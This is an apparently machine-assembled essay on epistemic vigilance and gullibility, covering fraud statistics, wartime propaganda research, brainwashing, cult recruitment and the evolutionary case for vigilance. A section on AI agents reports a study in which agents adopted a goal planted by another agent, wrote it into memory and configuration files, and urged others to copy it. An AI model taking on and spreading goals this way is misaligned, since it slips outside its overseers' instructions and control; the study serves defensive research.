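# Epistemic vigilance and gullibility: how well people and AI agents resist persuasion

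## What the dispute is about, and the terms it needs

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people use to decide how far to believe what others tell them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, proposed that all humans have such checks and that they evolved together with language, because listeners with no defence against liars would gain little from listening. Gullibility is the failing that these checks should prevent. Psychologists, philosophers and political scientists have long disputed how well the checks work. Researchers have started to ask the same question about AI systems since these began to work in teams and send each other messages.

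The dispute is about how easily people are persuaded. According to the vigilance school, people are hard to persuade against their own interests, so mass propaganda, preaching and advertising mostly fail. The psychologist Hugo Mercier is the best-known advocate of this view, and his *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviews the evidence for it. The older and more popular view is that people are easily led. Mercier told the 80,000 Hours podcast that conservatives since ancient Greece have used this older view to justify keeping the vote from the masses, and that the left has used it to explain why the oppressed do not revolt.

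Fraud supplies a familiar example of each. An easily led bank customer gets a fake security alert and moves money to "protect" it, sometimes everything in the account. Other people get such a message and keep their money. Reported losses to imposters of all kinds came to $3.5 billion in 2025, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports from the public. The agency received more than a million reports about imposters that year, and most involved no financial loss, as Agostino (2026) noted for CNBC in *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year*.

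Neither figure gives a success rate. Someone who sees through a fraud may be more willing to report it than someone who is ashamed of having paid, and nobody knows how many messages recipients discarded immediately. Total losses can be huge even when the success rate is tiny, if the fraudsters send enough messages. A good part of the dispute about gullibility arises because one side looks at totals and the other at rates.

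### Why a false belief does not prove gullibility

Mercier describes gullible people as "wont to accept harmful messages by being unduly deferent". Under this definition, a mistake counts as gullibility only if a person accepts a message that harms them, and does so because they defer to the sender more than the sender has earned.

People can also come to hold false beliefs with little or no persuasion. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier remarks that flat-Earthers ask their audience to look at the horizon and go by what they see. People who agree are relying on their own eyes, and would probably have thought the same if nobody had told them anything. Mercier's review concludes that when people accept misguided messages, the messages usually fit what they already believed.

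Deference can also be reasonable and still end in error. Sperber and colleagues give the case of Gil, who looks to be in his early twenties and mentions that he is 29. It is sensible to believe him, since people know their own age. If Gil were lying, his listener would hold a false belief without having been gullible. Other errors come from too little deference. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier points out that people who distrust vaccines, or who think an election was stolen, have all heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it.

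So a survey can find that a fifth of the public believes something absurd without showing that they are gullible. Researchers would also have to show that these people would not have believed it without the sender's word, and that they had no good grounds for taking that word. Very few surveys are designed to show either.

A fair criticism of the definition is that it makes the vigilance school's case rather easy. Mercier argues that shoppers are not gullible when an advertisement moves them from one toothpaste to a nearly identical one, because they lose nothing by switching. *Book Review*, a review of his work on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts this point and adds that manipulators can exploit the same responsiveness to small cues.

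The philosophers Porot and Mandelbaum go further in *Belief*, arguing that people automatically believe whatever they take in and reject it only afterwards, with effort. They cite experiments in which repetition alone raised people's ratings of a claim's truth, even for "The Earth is a perfect square". Someone who finds a claim more believable on the fifth hearing has not deferred to anyone in particular, so this is hardly gullibility by Mercier's definition. It is still a failure of vigilance, because nothing stopped the claim. Porot and Mandelbaum grant that people have a mechanism for rejecting claims, but doubt that it is switched on often enough. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two slogans suggest, and it can be tested experimentally.

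### Hearing, professing, acting and passing on

American drivers have lately been receiving fraudulent text messages that demand payment of an overdue road toll. According to a 2026 FTC alert, the senders often use the name of a real toll programme, such as E-ZPass, and threaten late fees or suspension of the vehicle's registration.

A driver who gets this text can do four things with it that arguments about persuasion often confuse. She can hear it (here, read and understand it), profess it by telling her husband that they owe a toll, act on it by paying, or pass it on to her sister. She can do one of these without doing another that seems to go with it. Sperber and colleagues stress that an audience can understand a message correctly and still not accept it. The driver may pay while half suspecting a fraud, because losing her registration would be worse than losing the money. If she forwards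 the text with the words "watch out for this one", she spreads the message without spreading belief in it.

These gaps matter because nobody can observe belief directly. Opinion polls record what people profess, sales and votes record what they do, and share counts on social media record what they pass on. *Misinformation on Misinformation*, by Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, warns against inferring belief from shares, since heavy engagement with a false story does not mean that those people believe it. One anecdote in Open Forum's *You can't handle the truth* is consistent with this. A woman challenged over a false story about Hillary Clinton answered that she did not care whether it was false, because she hated Clinton and wanted everyone to know.

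People can also profess a belief without acting on it. Mercier holds that many of the strangest popular convictions are idle beliefs, which people profess but seldom act on when doing so would require a sacrifice. His review finds that people are even less likely to accept beliefs that would require one. Even when a belief does accompany such action, the message may not have caused the action. For example, rumours of atrocities may precede an attack on a minority, but Mercier thinks that people who already want to attack look for a justification, and the rumour provides one. A correlation between rumours and riots can neither establish nor refute this causal claim.

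### Checking the sender and checking the message

Vigilance differs from distrust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else, mostly without noticing, and watches more closely when someone starts to weave.

The checks are of two kinds. Source vigilance means judging a message by its sender's competence, honesty and interests. Content vigilance means judging it by its arguments and by how well it fits what one already believes. The toll text calls for both. The driver can ask whether the sender is in a position to know what she owes, and what the sender stands to gain. She can also ask whether she has been on a toll road this month, and whether the state really suspends registrations over one unpaid toll. A recipient who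 does not own a car can dismiss the text on its content alone.

The FTC is recommending source vigilance when it advises drivers to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real, and to use nothing from the text. The name at the top of a message is weak evidence of who sent it, because the sender typed it. A phone number from an old bill is more reliable because it didn't come from the fraudster.

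Trust in a source can depend on the topic and the circumstances. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, one can generally trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Because judging every speaker on every topic takes effort, Sperber and colleagues note, people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness.

When a message contradicts what the recipient already thinks, the recipient has to weigh the two kinds of check against each other. Sperber and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the source seems unreliable, the recipient dismisses the message, as when a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner. If the source has authority and the existing belief is weak, the recipient corrects the belief, as with Gil's age. If a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the recipient has to revise either the belief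 or the trust, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought.

### AI agents, and where a goal can sit

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, files and messages. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets through training. A surrounding program gives the model text, and the model produces more text in reply. If the reply contains a command, such as one to open a file or write to another agent, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. The agent's context is all the text it has in front of it during a session. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built small teams of such agents for a coding project. Each agent could read and write files, run commands, send private messages to the others and keep notes in a memory file.

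Such a system can store a goal in any of three places, and the location determines who can put it there and how long it lasts.

- **In the context.** Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can try to plant a goal here, including another agent. It affects only that agent, and it goes when the context is wiped.
- **In an instruction file.** This is a stored file that the program loads into the agent's context at each start. A goal written there comes back after every wipe. In some systems the agent can edit the file, so that a goal it picked up in one conversation can govern all its later sessions. A human can still open the file and delete the line.
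- **In the weights.** Only training puts a goal here. Every copy of the model then has it in every session, and clearing contexts and files leaves it untouched.

A message from one agent to another changes the recipient's context, and perhaps its files, but never its weights. The weights still determine how the model responds when another agent proposes a new goal. A goal proposed in a message could enter a later model's weights if a developer trained that model on the agents' transcripts.

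Goal contagion occurs when an agent adopts a goal because another agent communicated it, and then passes the goal on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call goals and ideas that spread this way mind viruses. In their experiments, the converted agents wrote the goal into memory and configuration files and told each new host to copy it onward. Adopting a goal without passing it on does not count, because the goal stops spreading, and neither does forwarding the text as a warning, because the agent has not adopted the goal. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish goal contagion from attacks in which a shared memory store copies malicious text word for word, since the spread then depends little on how well agents screen messages.

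### The spread threshold

Whether a goal, or a rumour among people, grows or fades can be put in one line of arithmetic, borrowed from the study of epidemics:

R = k × a × s

Here k is the number of others each convert contacts, a is the chance that a contact accepts, and s is the chance that someone who accepts passes it on. R is then the average number of new spreaders each spreader makes. If R is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before, and if it is below 1, the chain dies out. The spread threshold is R = 1.

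If recipients screen well, perhaps only 5% of contacts accept the message, and half of those pass it on. Each contact yields an average of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 new spreaders, so the message grows only if each spreader reaches more than 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 others. If the acceptance rate halves, that threshold doubles to 80. The table keeps s, the share of accepters who pass the message on, at 50% throughout.

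| Chance that a contact accepts (a) | Contacts needed for growth (k above) | R at 60 contacts | R at 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 50 |
| 5% | 40 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 2.5% | 80 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.3 | 5 |

At 60 contacts, cutting the acceptance rate from 5% to 2.5% makes a message die out instead of spreading. At 1,000 contacts, even a filter that stops 99% of messages is far too weak to prevent spread. Spread depends on both the acceptance rate and the amount of contact, so we can't judge whether a population is safe from the acceptance rate alone, however low it is.

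The threshold applies to messages that spread from one convert to the next. Broadcasters and fraudsters can succeed without reaching it because they contact people directly. For example, people who pay a fake toll after receiving a scam text don't pass the scam on to their friends, so s and R are both zero. But if one recipient in a thousand pays, a million texts still produce a thousand victims.

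The formula also treats everyone as equally persuadable and every contact as new, but in a small group a convert soon runs out of new people to tell. It treats a as fixed, although repetition may raise it, and so may conformity (moving to a position because a majority appears to hold it).

The number of contacts is often the easiest of the three quantities to change, at least among agents, because whoever builds the system decides which agents each one can message. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried two layouts with teams of six. In one, the agent that started with the planted goal could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. In this second layout k is 1 for the starting agent, so the first step can produce at most one new spreader, however persuasive the message. Goals that had spread in the open layout did much worse in the restricted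 one, mostly because they failed at the second hop, though they got through in some trials. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of restricting contacts a little, since the researchers had refined the messages for the open layout.

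## Fears of propaganda and brainwashing, and the first counts, 1895–1989

Writers compared ideas to infections long before anyone counted converts. In *The Crowd* (1895), the French author Gustave Le Bon wrote that beliefs in a crowd are as contagious as microbes. He thought people in a crowd lose the judgement they have when alone and become as suggestible as a hypnotist's patient. In his view, a leader can persuade them by assertion and repetition, without arguments, and the beliefs then spread by imitation. In terms of the spread formula, Le Bon assumed an acceptance rate close to 1. His evidence was anecdotal, much of it from the French Revolution.

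The First World War seemed to extend the danger to people reading newspapers at home. In *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described how the warring governments stirred up hatred of the enemy, courted neutral countries and tried to demoralise the other side's troops. He considered propaganda one of the most powerful instruments of the modern world. But he studied the messages and their senders, and had no measure of how many readers believed what they read. Sample surveys could have provided one, but they were only then being developed. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) dates their basic techniques to the 1920s.

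Later textbooks used the names "hypodermic needle" and "magic bullet" theory for the view that messages act directly on audiences. Probably few researchers ever held this view. Klapper's *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) used "hypodermic effect" for the approach his colleagues were leaving behind. Historians such as Jefferson Pooley suspect that the post-war generation made its predecessors look cruder than they were. Lasswell, for example, thought that propagandists depended on prejudices their audiences already had.

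The public did fear propaganda, and a radio play seemed to confirm that fear. On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* as a series of news bulletins about a Martian invasion. According to Lowery and De Fleur, the psychologist Hadley Cantril concluded that at least six million people heard it and at least one million, about one listener in six, were badly frightened. Many of the frightened had tuned in too late to hear that it was a play, and they had good reason to trust radio, which was by then their main source of news. Cantril's figures may be too high, because they rest on what people remembered after weeks of headlines about a panic. A ratings firm that telephoned about 5,000 households that night found only about 2 percent listening to Welles.

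### Counting voters and soldiers

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet made the first large count of what a campaign does to voters. They studied the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, and published the results in *The People's Choice* (1944). Fifteen local interviewers questioned 2,400 voters between May and October, according to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and ‘40s (A Sampling)*. A main panel of 600 answered questions every month. The other 1,800 were interviewed only once more, so the researchers could check whether the monthly questioning itself was changing people's minds.

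A panel reveals movements that separate polls miss. If fifty voters switch from Roosevelt to Willkie while fifty others switch the opposite way, two polls of different people show no change. Jeřábek (2000) lists the types of voter the panel let the researchers distinguish. "Constants" kept their choice throughout, "crystallisers" started undecided and settled on a side, "waverers" left their candidate for a while and came back, and "party changers" ended up on the other side.

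The book classed only 8 percent of the panel as converted, and 53 percent as reinforced in a choice they had already made. Klapper put the ratio of reinforcement to conversion at about ten to one, which is higher than those percentages give, and at nine to one in a similar study of Elmira, New York, in 1948. Voters mostly read and listened to their own side. Many also learned about politics from acquaintances who followed the campaign closely. This led the researchers to the idea of a "two-step flow", in which the media reach these opinion leaders first and everyone else through them.

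The US Army could withhold the message from a comparison group, which was impossible in Ohio. It had commissioned a series of films, *Why We Fight*, to explain the war to recruits. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield showed the films to some units and not to others, then gave both groups an anonymous questionnaire that seemed unrelated to the films. They reported the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949).

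The men learned a great deal. Of those who saw *The Battle of Britain*, 78 percent knew that the British had protected their grounded aircraft by scattering them around the airfields, compared with 21 percent of those who had not seen it. Opinions about the British war effort changed less, and the soldiers' willingness to fight, which the whole series was meant to increase, hardly changed.

Another of these experiments, early in 1945, had a different result. The researchers played soldiers a radio talk arguing that the war with Japan would last longer than most people expected. The share who expected at least another year and a half of war rose by about 20 percentage points, while it barely changed among soldiers who didn't hear the talk. The soldiers had no stake in their original estimates and the speaker plausibly knew more than they did, so many of them changed their minds. People who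 screen messages this way can accept a credible forecast and still reject an appeal to risk their lives.

### What Klapper concluded, and what the studies could not detect

Joseph Klapper, a researcher at Columbia University, drew such findings together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), the book associated with the phrase "minimal effects". He had already argued in a 1957 article that mass communication rarely changes people by itself, because it works through other influences that mostly favour what people already think. People choose what they read, and they remember the parts they like. They also belong to groups that share their opinions, and they can lose standing in the group if they change their minds.

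By the same argument, persuasion should succeed on new issues, where neither people nor their friends have settled opinions, and when a group stops protecting its members from outside influence. Klapper's example of the second case is German and North Korean soldiers, who ignored American propaganda as long as their unit held together and became receptive once it fell apart. By then surrender was also the sensible thing to do, so the leaflets were not the only reason soldiers gave up.

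These studies could not establish "minimal effects." The Erie County panel had no comparison group that missed the campaign. A lifelong Republican who voted for Willkie counts as reinforced whether the campaign kept him from defecting or had no effect on him. Both parties were also campaigning, so their effects could have cancelled each other out.

The panel was also too small to detect modest effects. Random switching by 8 percent of 600 people would often produce a net shift of one or two percentage points. A smaller shift could have changed who won the popular vote in 1960, when John F. Kennedy led by less than a fifth of a point.

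None of these studies could detect slow influence. Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, objects that Lazarsfeld's school looked for specific, measurable, short-term effects on individuals, and concluded from their scarcity that the media matter little to public opinion. Twenty years of newspapers might shape what a voter regards as a political question, but interviews from May to October would not show it. Maxwell McCombs, in his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, adds that several of the Erie County findings may hold only for a time before television, when most voters identified strongly with a party.

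Klapper's answer about propaganda without competition was also weak. He accepted that such propaganda works, but held that a monopoly can exist only for views so widely shared that nobody opposes them. A dictatorship can also create a monopoly by jailing the opposition. Economists have since measured the effects of broadcasts in Nazi Germany and Rwanda. The minimal-effects studies could not have shown these effects because they were conducted in a democracy with a free press.

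### Pressure from a group

If the group protects people from propaganda, it might also lead them to accept something false. Post-war social psychology gave humans a reputation as natural conformists (Darwinian Business, *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier*, 2022). Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s did much to establish that reputation.

Asch seated a student among six to eight people who were secretly working with the experimenter. Everyone looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. In 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in 37 percent of those rounds, though about a quarter of the students never did. People who judged alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

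In one variation of Asch's experiment, one confederate gave the right answer, and the students' errors fell to about a quarter of their former level. In another, the students wrote their answers down privately, and conformity fell by about two-thirds. Most of those who had yielded in public were therefore saying something they did not believe, to avoid standing out. For the rest, it was not absurd to doubt their own eyes, because seven people who agree and have no obvious reason to lie are real evidence about the length of a line. We can learn little from Asch's results about how people respond to a majority that has something to gain, since his students had no reason to suspect that it did.

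### Prisoners in Korea and China

The journalist Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, for methods that supposedly let Chinese communists replace a person's convictions. The Korean War made the idea famous, because American prisoners signed peace petitions, broadcast for the enemy and confessed to germ warfare, and 21 of them refused to go home when it ended. Even Klapper, who doubted the power of the media, called the potential of such techniques appalling. In experiments, people who had to defend an opinion in public had become more likely to adopt it, and he believed the communists had refined this effect into brainwashing.

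Only 21 of the roughly 4,400 Americans who survived captivity stayed behind, fewer than one in 200, and most of those 21 later left China. Refusing to go home was also not reliable evidence of conversion. About 14,000 Chinese prisoners refused to return to China and went to Taiwan, many of them after violent pressure from anti-communist prisoners in the camps.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners as they came home in 1953. He found that their captors had removed officers and trusted leaders, planted informers so that the men stopped confiding in each other, and withheld letters containing good news. The captors first asked for small concessions, such as a mild statement that the United States was not perfect, and built on each one. This amounted to a deliberate attack on the group loyalty that Klapper thought protected soldiers. It produced a fair amount of collaboration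 but very little conversion, because men who are hungry and afraid will sign a statement without believing it. An army study by Julius Segal classed about 15 percent of the prisoners as collaborators and 5 percent as active resisters, with everyone else in between.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied harsher cases in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), for which he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had come to Hong Kong after "thought reform" in Chinese prisons and universities. Interrogators had kept some of the Westerners in chains and without sleep for weeks, while cellmates denounced them around the clock. Many left prison confused and partly persuaded of their guilt, but few remained converts once they had lived among other people for a while. Lifton's sample favours that result, because he could interview only people who had left China, and committed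 converts had less reason to leave. The prisoner figures don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

### The workshop guests of the Unification Church

In the 1970s many people had the same fear about new religions, above all Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. Newspapers called its members Moonies, a name that Barker notes members now find derogatory. Some parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children and argue them out of the faith.

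Sociologists already had another explanation. John Lofland and Rodney Stark had watched the church's first American mission, a small group in California, in the early 1960s, and published a model of conversion in 1965. The converts had been under strain for some time, saw their problems in religious terms and were already looking for a new faith when they met the group at a turning point, such as a move or the loss of a job. Conversion then depended on relationships. Converts formed friendships inside the group, had few or weak ties outside it, and spent so much time with members that they became active recruiters themselves. Several befriended members before accepting the doctrine.

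Lofland and Stark studied few cases and had no proper comparison with people who had similar troubles but did not join. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter supplied a comparison in *Psychological induction into the large-group* by testing guests at several points in a 21-day sequence of church workshops. After the first two days 71 percent left, and in the end 9 percent joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than guests who dropped out late, but they accepted the church's beliefs no more firmly and felt no closer to the group.

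Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied British recruits to the Unification Church after a member asked whether she would do so if the church gave her access (Barker, 2011). Her questionnaires from 1978–79 covered 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to the archive BRIN. In *The making of a moonie*, Barker (1984) tried to determine whether recruits had chosen to join or been brainwashed. If the workshops overpowered people's judgement, most of the guests should have joined.

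Ten percent of the people who came to a two-day Unification Church workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were full-time members two years later, according to a review in The Spectator (1984). Fewer than one in 200 of all the people who visited a centre were still in the movement after two years, according to another summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*. If 4 percent of workshop guests stayed, and they made up less than 0.5 percent of all visitors, then fewer than one in eight visitors attended a workshop.

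| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a centre | more than 8,000 | |
| Attended a two-day workshop | 1,000 | under 12.5% |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 10% |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 40% |

The last row counts against the brainwashing theory as much as the others do. Sixty of the hundred who joined had left within two years, even though they had lived among believers and heard the doctrine every day.

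Critics of the church have found the same 4 percent alarming. Only about 1 percent of the audience at Billy Graham's revival meetings came forward when he called, and they then went home to their families and jobs, whereas the church gained full-time workers from a weekend. That is a fair point about the harm, and 4 percent is a high response rate by advertising standards. But the guests had volunteered for a religious weekend, and most visitors had lost interest before that stage, so the rate is weak evidence of how the average person would respond.

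If every lasting member recruits, then by the spread formula each must bring 25 people to a workshop, or more than 200 to a centre, to produce one successor at these rates. Few people can do that, and full-time membership in the United States never exceeded a few thousand.

Most of the people in Barker's funnel knew whom they were visiting. In the San Francisco area, however, recruiters often concealed the church's name until guests were at a camp in the country. In a 1989 book, Galanter estimated from conversations with members that deception had brought in about half of the American recruits of the early 1970s. People who don't know who their hosts are can't take the hosts' interests into account, as source vigilance requires. Deception probably got more people to the camp, but it is less clear whether it kept them there, since they eventually learned the name and could leave.

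### Jonestown

On 18 November 1978, 909 members of the Peoples Temple died at Jonestown, their jungle settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking or being given cyanide on the orders of their leader, Jim Jones. Even if few of the people such a group approaches end up joining, these deaths are difficult to reconcile with the idea that people are hard to persuade against their interests.

About a third of the dead were children, whom adults poisoned first. Armed guards surrounded the pavilion, and survivors and investigators reported that some adults received the poison by injection. The children and the injected adults were murdered, while others drank voluntarily, though nobody can now establish how many. In a recording from that afternoon, one woman, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down.

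According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, no one would join a cult that asked for suicide at the outset, and members get there through gradually escalating commitments. The Peoples Temple began with church services, racial integration and practical help for the poor and elderly, so members had reason to trust Jim Jones. He then asked for a growing share of their income, and later for their houses. He also asked them to sign false confessions that he could use against them. In Guyana, he held suicide rehearsals at which people drank what he told them was poison.

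Such a sequence changes the people who go through it, and it also filters out those who are less willing to obey. If a group of 1,000 people faces six demands, each harder than the last, and loses half its members each time, about 16 will remain, and a visitor who meets only those 16 will find them astonishingly obedient. The real numbers were less extreme, but the Temple had several thousand members in California, and only about a thousand moved to Guyana, while those least willing to follow Jones mostly stayed behind.

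Those who went found it very hard to leave. Guards watched the paths, the staff held the passports and censored the mail, and Jones was the main source of news about the outside world. Whole families lived there, so fleeing meant abandoning parents or children. Around fifteen people still asked to leave with Leo Ryan, the congressman who came to inspect the settlement. Gunmen from the Temple killed him and four others at the airstrip.

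Selection, isolation, family ties and stepwise commitment explain how a group that few people join can lead its members to such extremes. But they don't fully reconcile Jonestown with the vigilance school's view. Adults who drank the poison willingly because Jones told them to were gullible by Mercier's own definition, since they accepted a fatal message out of undue deference. The counts from the Unification Church show that outsiders rarely join, but they don't measure how well members can still judge what they are told. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in 1998 that research on brainwashing should focus on members and ask how groups make leaving harder.

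### The prophecy that failed

One famous study seemed to show that believers hold on to their beliefs even when events refute them. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, along with paid observers, joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that the believers had shunned publicity until the saucers failed to come, and then became more convinced and began to recruit. Martin said she had received a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find contradictions among their beliefs and actions unpleasant and will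 adjust a belief to remove them.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which the archive holding Festinger's papers had recently unsealed. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's chief follower, sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The researchers wrote that apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine did in September. They also classified similar events differently. They treated early December as a quiet period, although Martin and a follower spent over an hour then explaining the prophecy to a man selling cemetery plots, but they used her hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the new zeal.

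Riecken's conduct on the decisive night was worse. Martin's followers treated him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he had encouraged them. After the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead gave a passionate speech about faith, and Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. Festinger and his colleagues presented this as a spontaneous reaction, though one of them had provoked it. Researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

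The belief did not last either. Kelly found that Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up. The group dissolved, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings contain no defence of the prophecy. Studies of other groups mostly agree. Pentecostals whose apocalypse failed to arrive did not start recruiting, a Baha'i sect lost members and conviction, and Jehovah's Witnesses made fewer converts after the dates they had predicted passed. Scholars who thought sects usually survive such failures had often studied the ones that survived, which are easier to find.

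Kelly has better evidence about the recruiting and Riecken's interference than about what the followers privately believed. He found no record that the Laugheads ever recanted, and inferred their loss of faith from their silence about the prophecy. Martin may have been saving face with the magazine. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFO belief in general deepened. The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied that the theory rests on many other experiments. They also pointed out that Festinger had listed five conditions for beliefs to intensify after a failure, and never predicted that this would always happen or last forever.

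The surviving evidence suggests that Martin's followers dropped her failed prediction but kept the beliefs that events could not refute. Most of them had believed in space visitors and psychic messages before they met her, and she added a date that anyone could check.

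## The evolutionary argument for vigilance and its laboratory tests, 1978–2020

The vigilance school's main argument comes from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, many researchers of animal behaviour thought that songs, calls and threat displays benefited both sides by sharing information. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs rejected this view in a 1978 paper, "Animal signals: Information or manipulation?" Natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so they expected animals to signal whatever would make others act to the signaller's advantage. If such signals carried any information, they wrote, it was "likely to be false". Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, report that the ethologist Robert Hinde accused them of attacking a straw man. But almost all researchers since the 1970s have shared Dawkins and Krebs's assumption that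 selection acts mainly on individuals.

Natural selection acts on the receivers of signals as well as the senders. A bird that gave the alarm call when no predator was near could eat the food the others dropped as they fled. But if false alarms became common, birds that ignored the call would do better than birds that fled. Eventually no bird would respond, and calling would be useless even to the cheats. Sperber and colleagues mention that vervets and rhesus monkeys stop acting on the calls of an individual that has raised a series of false alarms.

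A signal can therefore last only if receivers gain, on average, from responding to it. Searcy and Nowicki call such a signal "honest on average", but a system can meet that standard and still contain plenty of deception. The biologist Andrew Hein and his colleagues concluded from mathematical models that misinformation is probably part of every communication system in nature, as Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times. Misinformation can also do harm, since fish that react to too many false alarms may not survive.

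In a second paper, in 1984, Krebs and Dawkins argued that how signals evolve depends on whether the interests of signallers and receivers conflict. According to Noble's summary in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, conflict leads to an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, with ever more costly signals, while common interests lead to cheap "conspiratorial whispers". Hurd describes the receivers' part in the arms race as growing "sales resistance".

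Human speech does not fit this scheme well, because speaking takes little effort even between people whose interests conflict. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sickly bird can't grow a good one, but a lie is as easy to say as the truth. So something else must explain why people still benefit from listening to each other.

### When checking pays

Sperber and colleagues make their case in words, and some simple arithmetic shows what it requires. Suppose a share q of the messages people hear is honest. Believing an honest message brings a benefit b, believing a deceptive one costs c, and disregarding a message brings nothing either way. On average, someone who believes everything gets this much per message:

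qb − (1 − q)c

A vigilant listener accepts a fraction h of the honest messages and a fraction d of the deceptive ones, and each check costs her m in time and effort. She gets:

qhb − (1 − q)dc − m

She does better than the trusting listener when:

(1 − q)(1 − d)c > q(1 − h)b + m

The left side is the harm she avoids by rejecting lies. The right side is the benefit she misses by rejecting honest messages, plus the effort of checking.

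Suppose 80 percent of messages are honest, and a lie does three times as much harm as an honest message does good (b = 1, c = 3). The vigilant listener accepts 95 percent of honest messages and 40 percent of lies, and each check reduces the listener's payoff by 0.05. The left side is 0.2 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.36, and the right side is 0.8 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.09. The left side is four times the right, so vigilance is worthwhile even though this listener still accepts 40 percent of lies. The table shows the results when only the share of honest messages changes.

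| Honest share of messages (q) | Payoff from believing everything | Payoff from checking | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.86 | Believe everything |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.47 | Check |
| 70% | −0.20 | 0.26 | Check |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.18 | Ignore everything |

With these numbers, checking is a waste of effort once more than about 95 percent of messages are honest. Below 75 percent, people who believe everything would be better off not listening at all, while people who check still benefit from listening until honesty falls to about 58 percent. Vigilance is therefore necessary for communication between 58 and 75 percent, and merely useful between 75 and 95 percent. The philosopher Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, distinguishes the same two versions of the evolutionary argument. The weaker version, that vigilance is merely useful, is easier to defend because it doesn't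 assume that lying is rampant, but it does assume that checking takes little effort.

The harm from being wrong, c, also varies from message to message. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a radio remark about a sport the listener neither knows nor cares about. A false belief about it would do no harm, so she has no reason to check. If a stranger asks for her bank password, c is large and even a laborious check is worthwhile. If the argument is right, people will check most where a mistake would hurt and where their interests differ from the speaker's. There should be little checking where interests coincide completely, as among the cells of one body or, supposedly, copies of one AI model.

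### How Sperber and colleagues build their case

Sperber and colleagues start from the premise that a listener wants true and relevant information, whereas a speaker wants to affect the listener, which a falsehood may do better than the truth. Because people everywhere still talk and listen to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average.

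They then explain how people can check so much speech without wearing themselves out, starting with how people understand a sentence. In their example, Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for Joan to bring to a dinner party, because he thinks she is an underpaid junior academic. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." If Andy interpreted this to fit his own beliefs, he would take it to mean only that Joan has some money, as nearly everyone does. Instead, he understands Barbara to mean that Joan is well off, because that would be worth telling him if it were true. To understand her, he has to treat her remark as if he were going to accept it, but he can still decide that she is wrong.

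Understanding a remark also brings to mind some of the beliefs needed to check it. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You recall that medical training takes many years and notice a conflict without looking for one. You now have to doubt either Lucy or your belief that Gil is a doctor. Most of the effort has already gone into understanding the remark, so this kind of content vigilance takes little more, but it misses conflicts with beliefs that did not come to mind.

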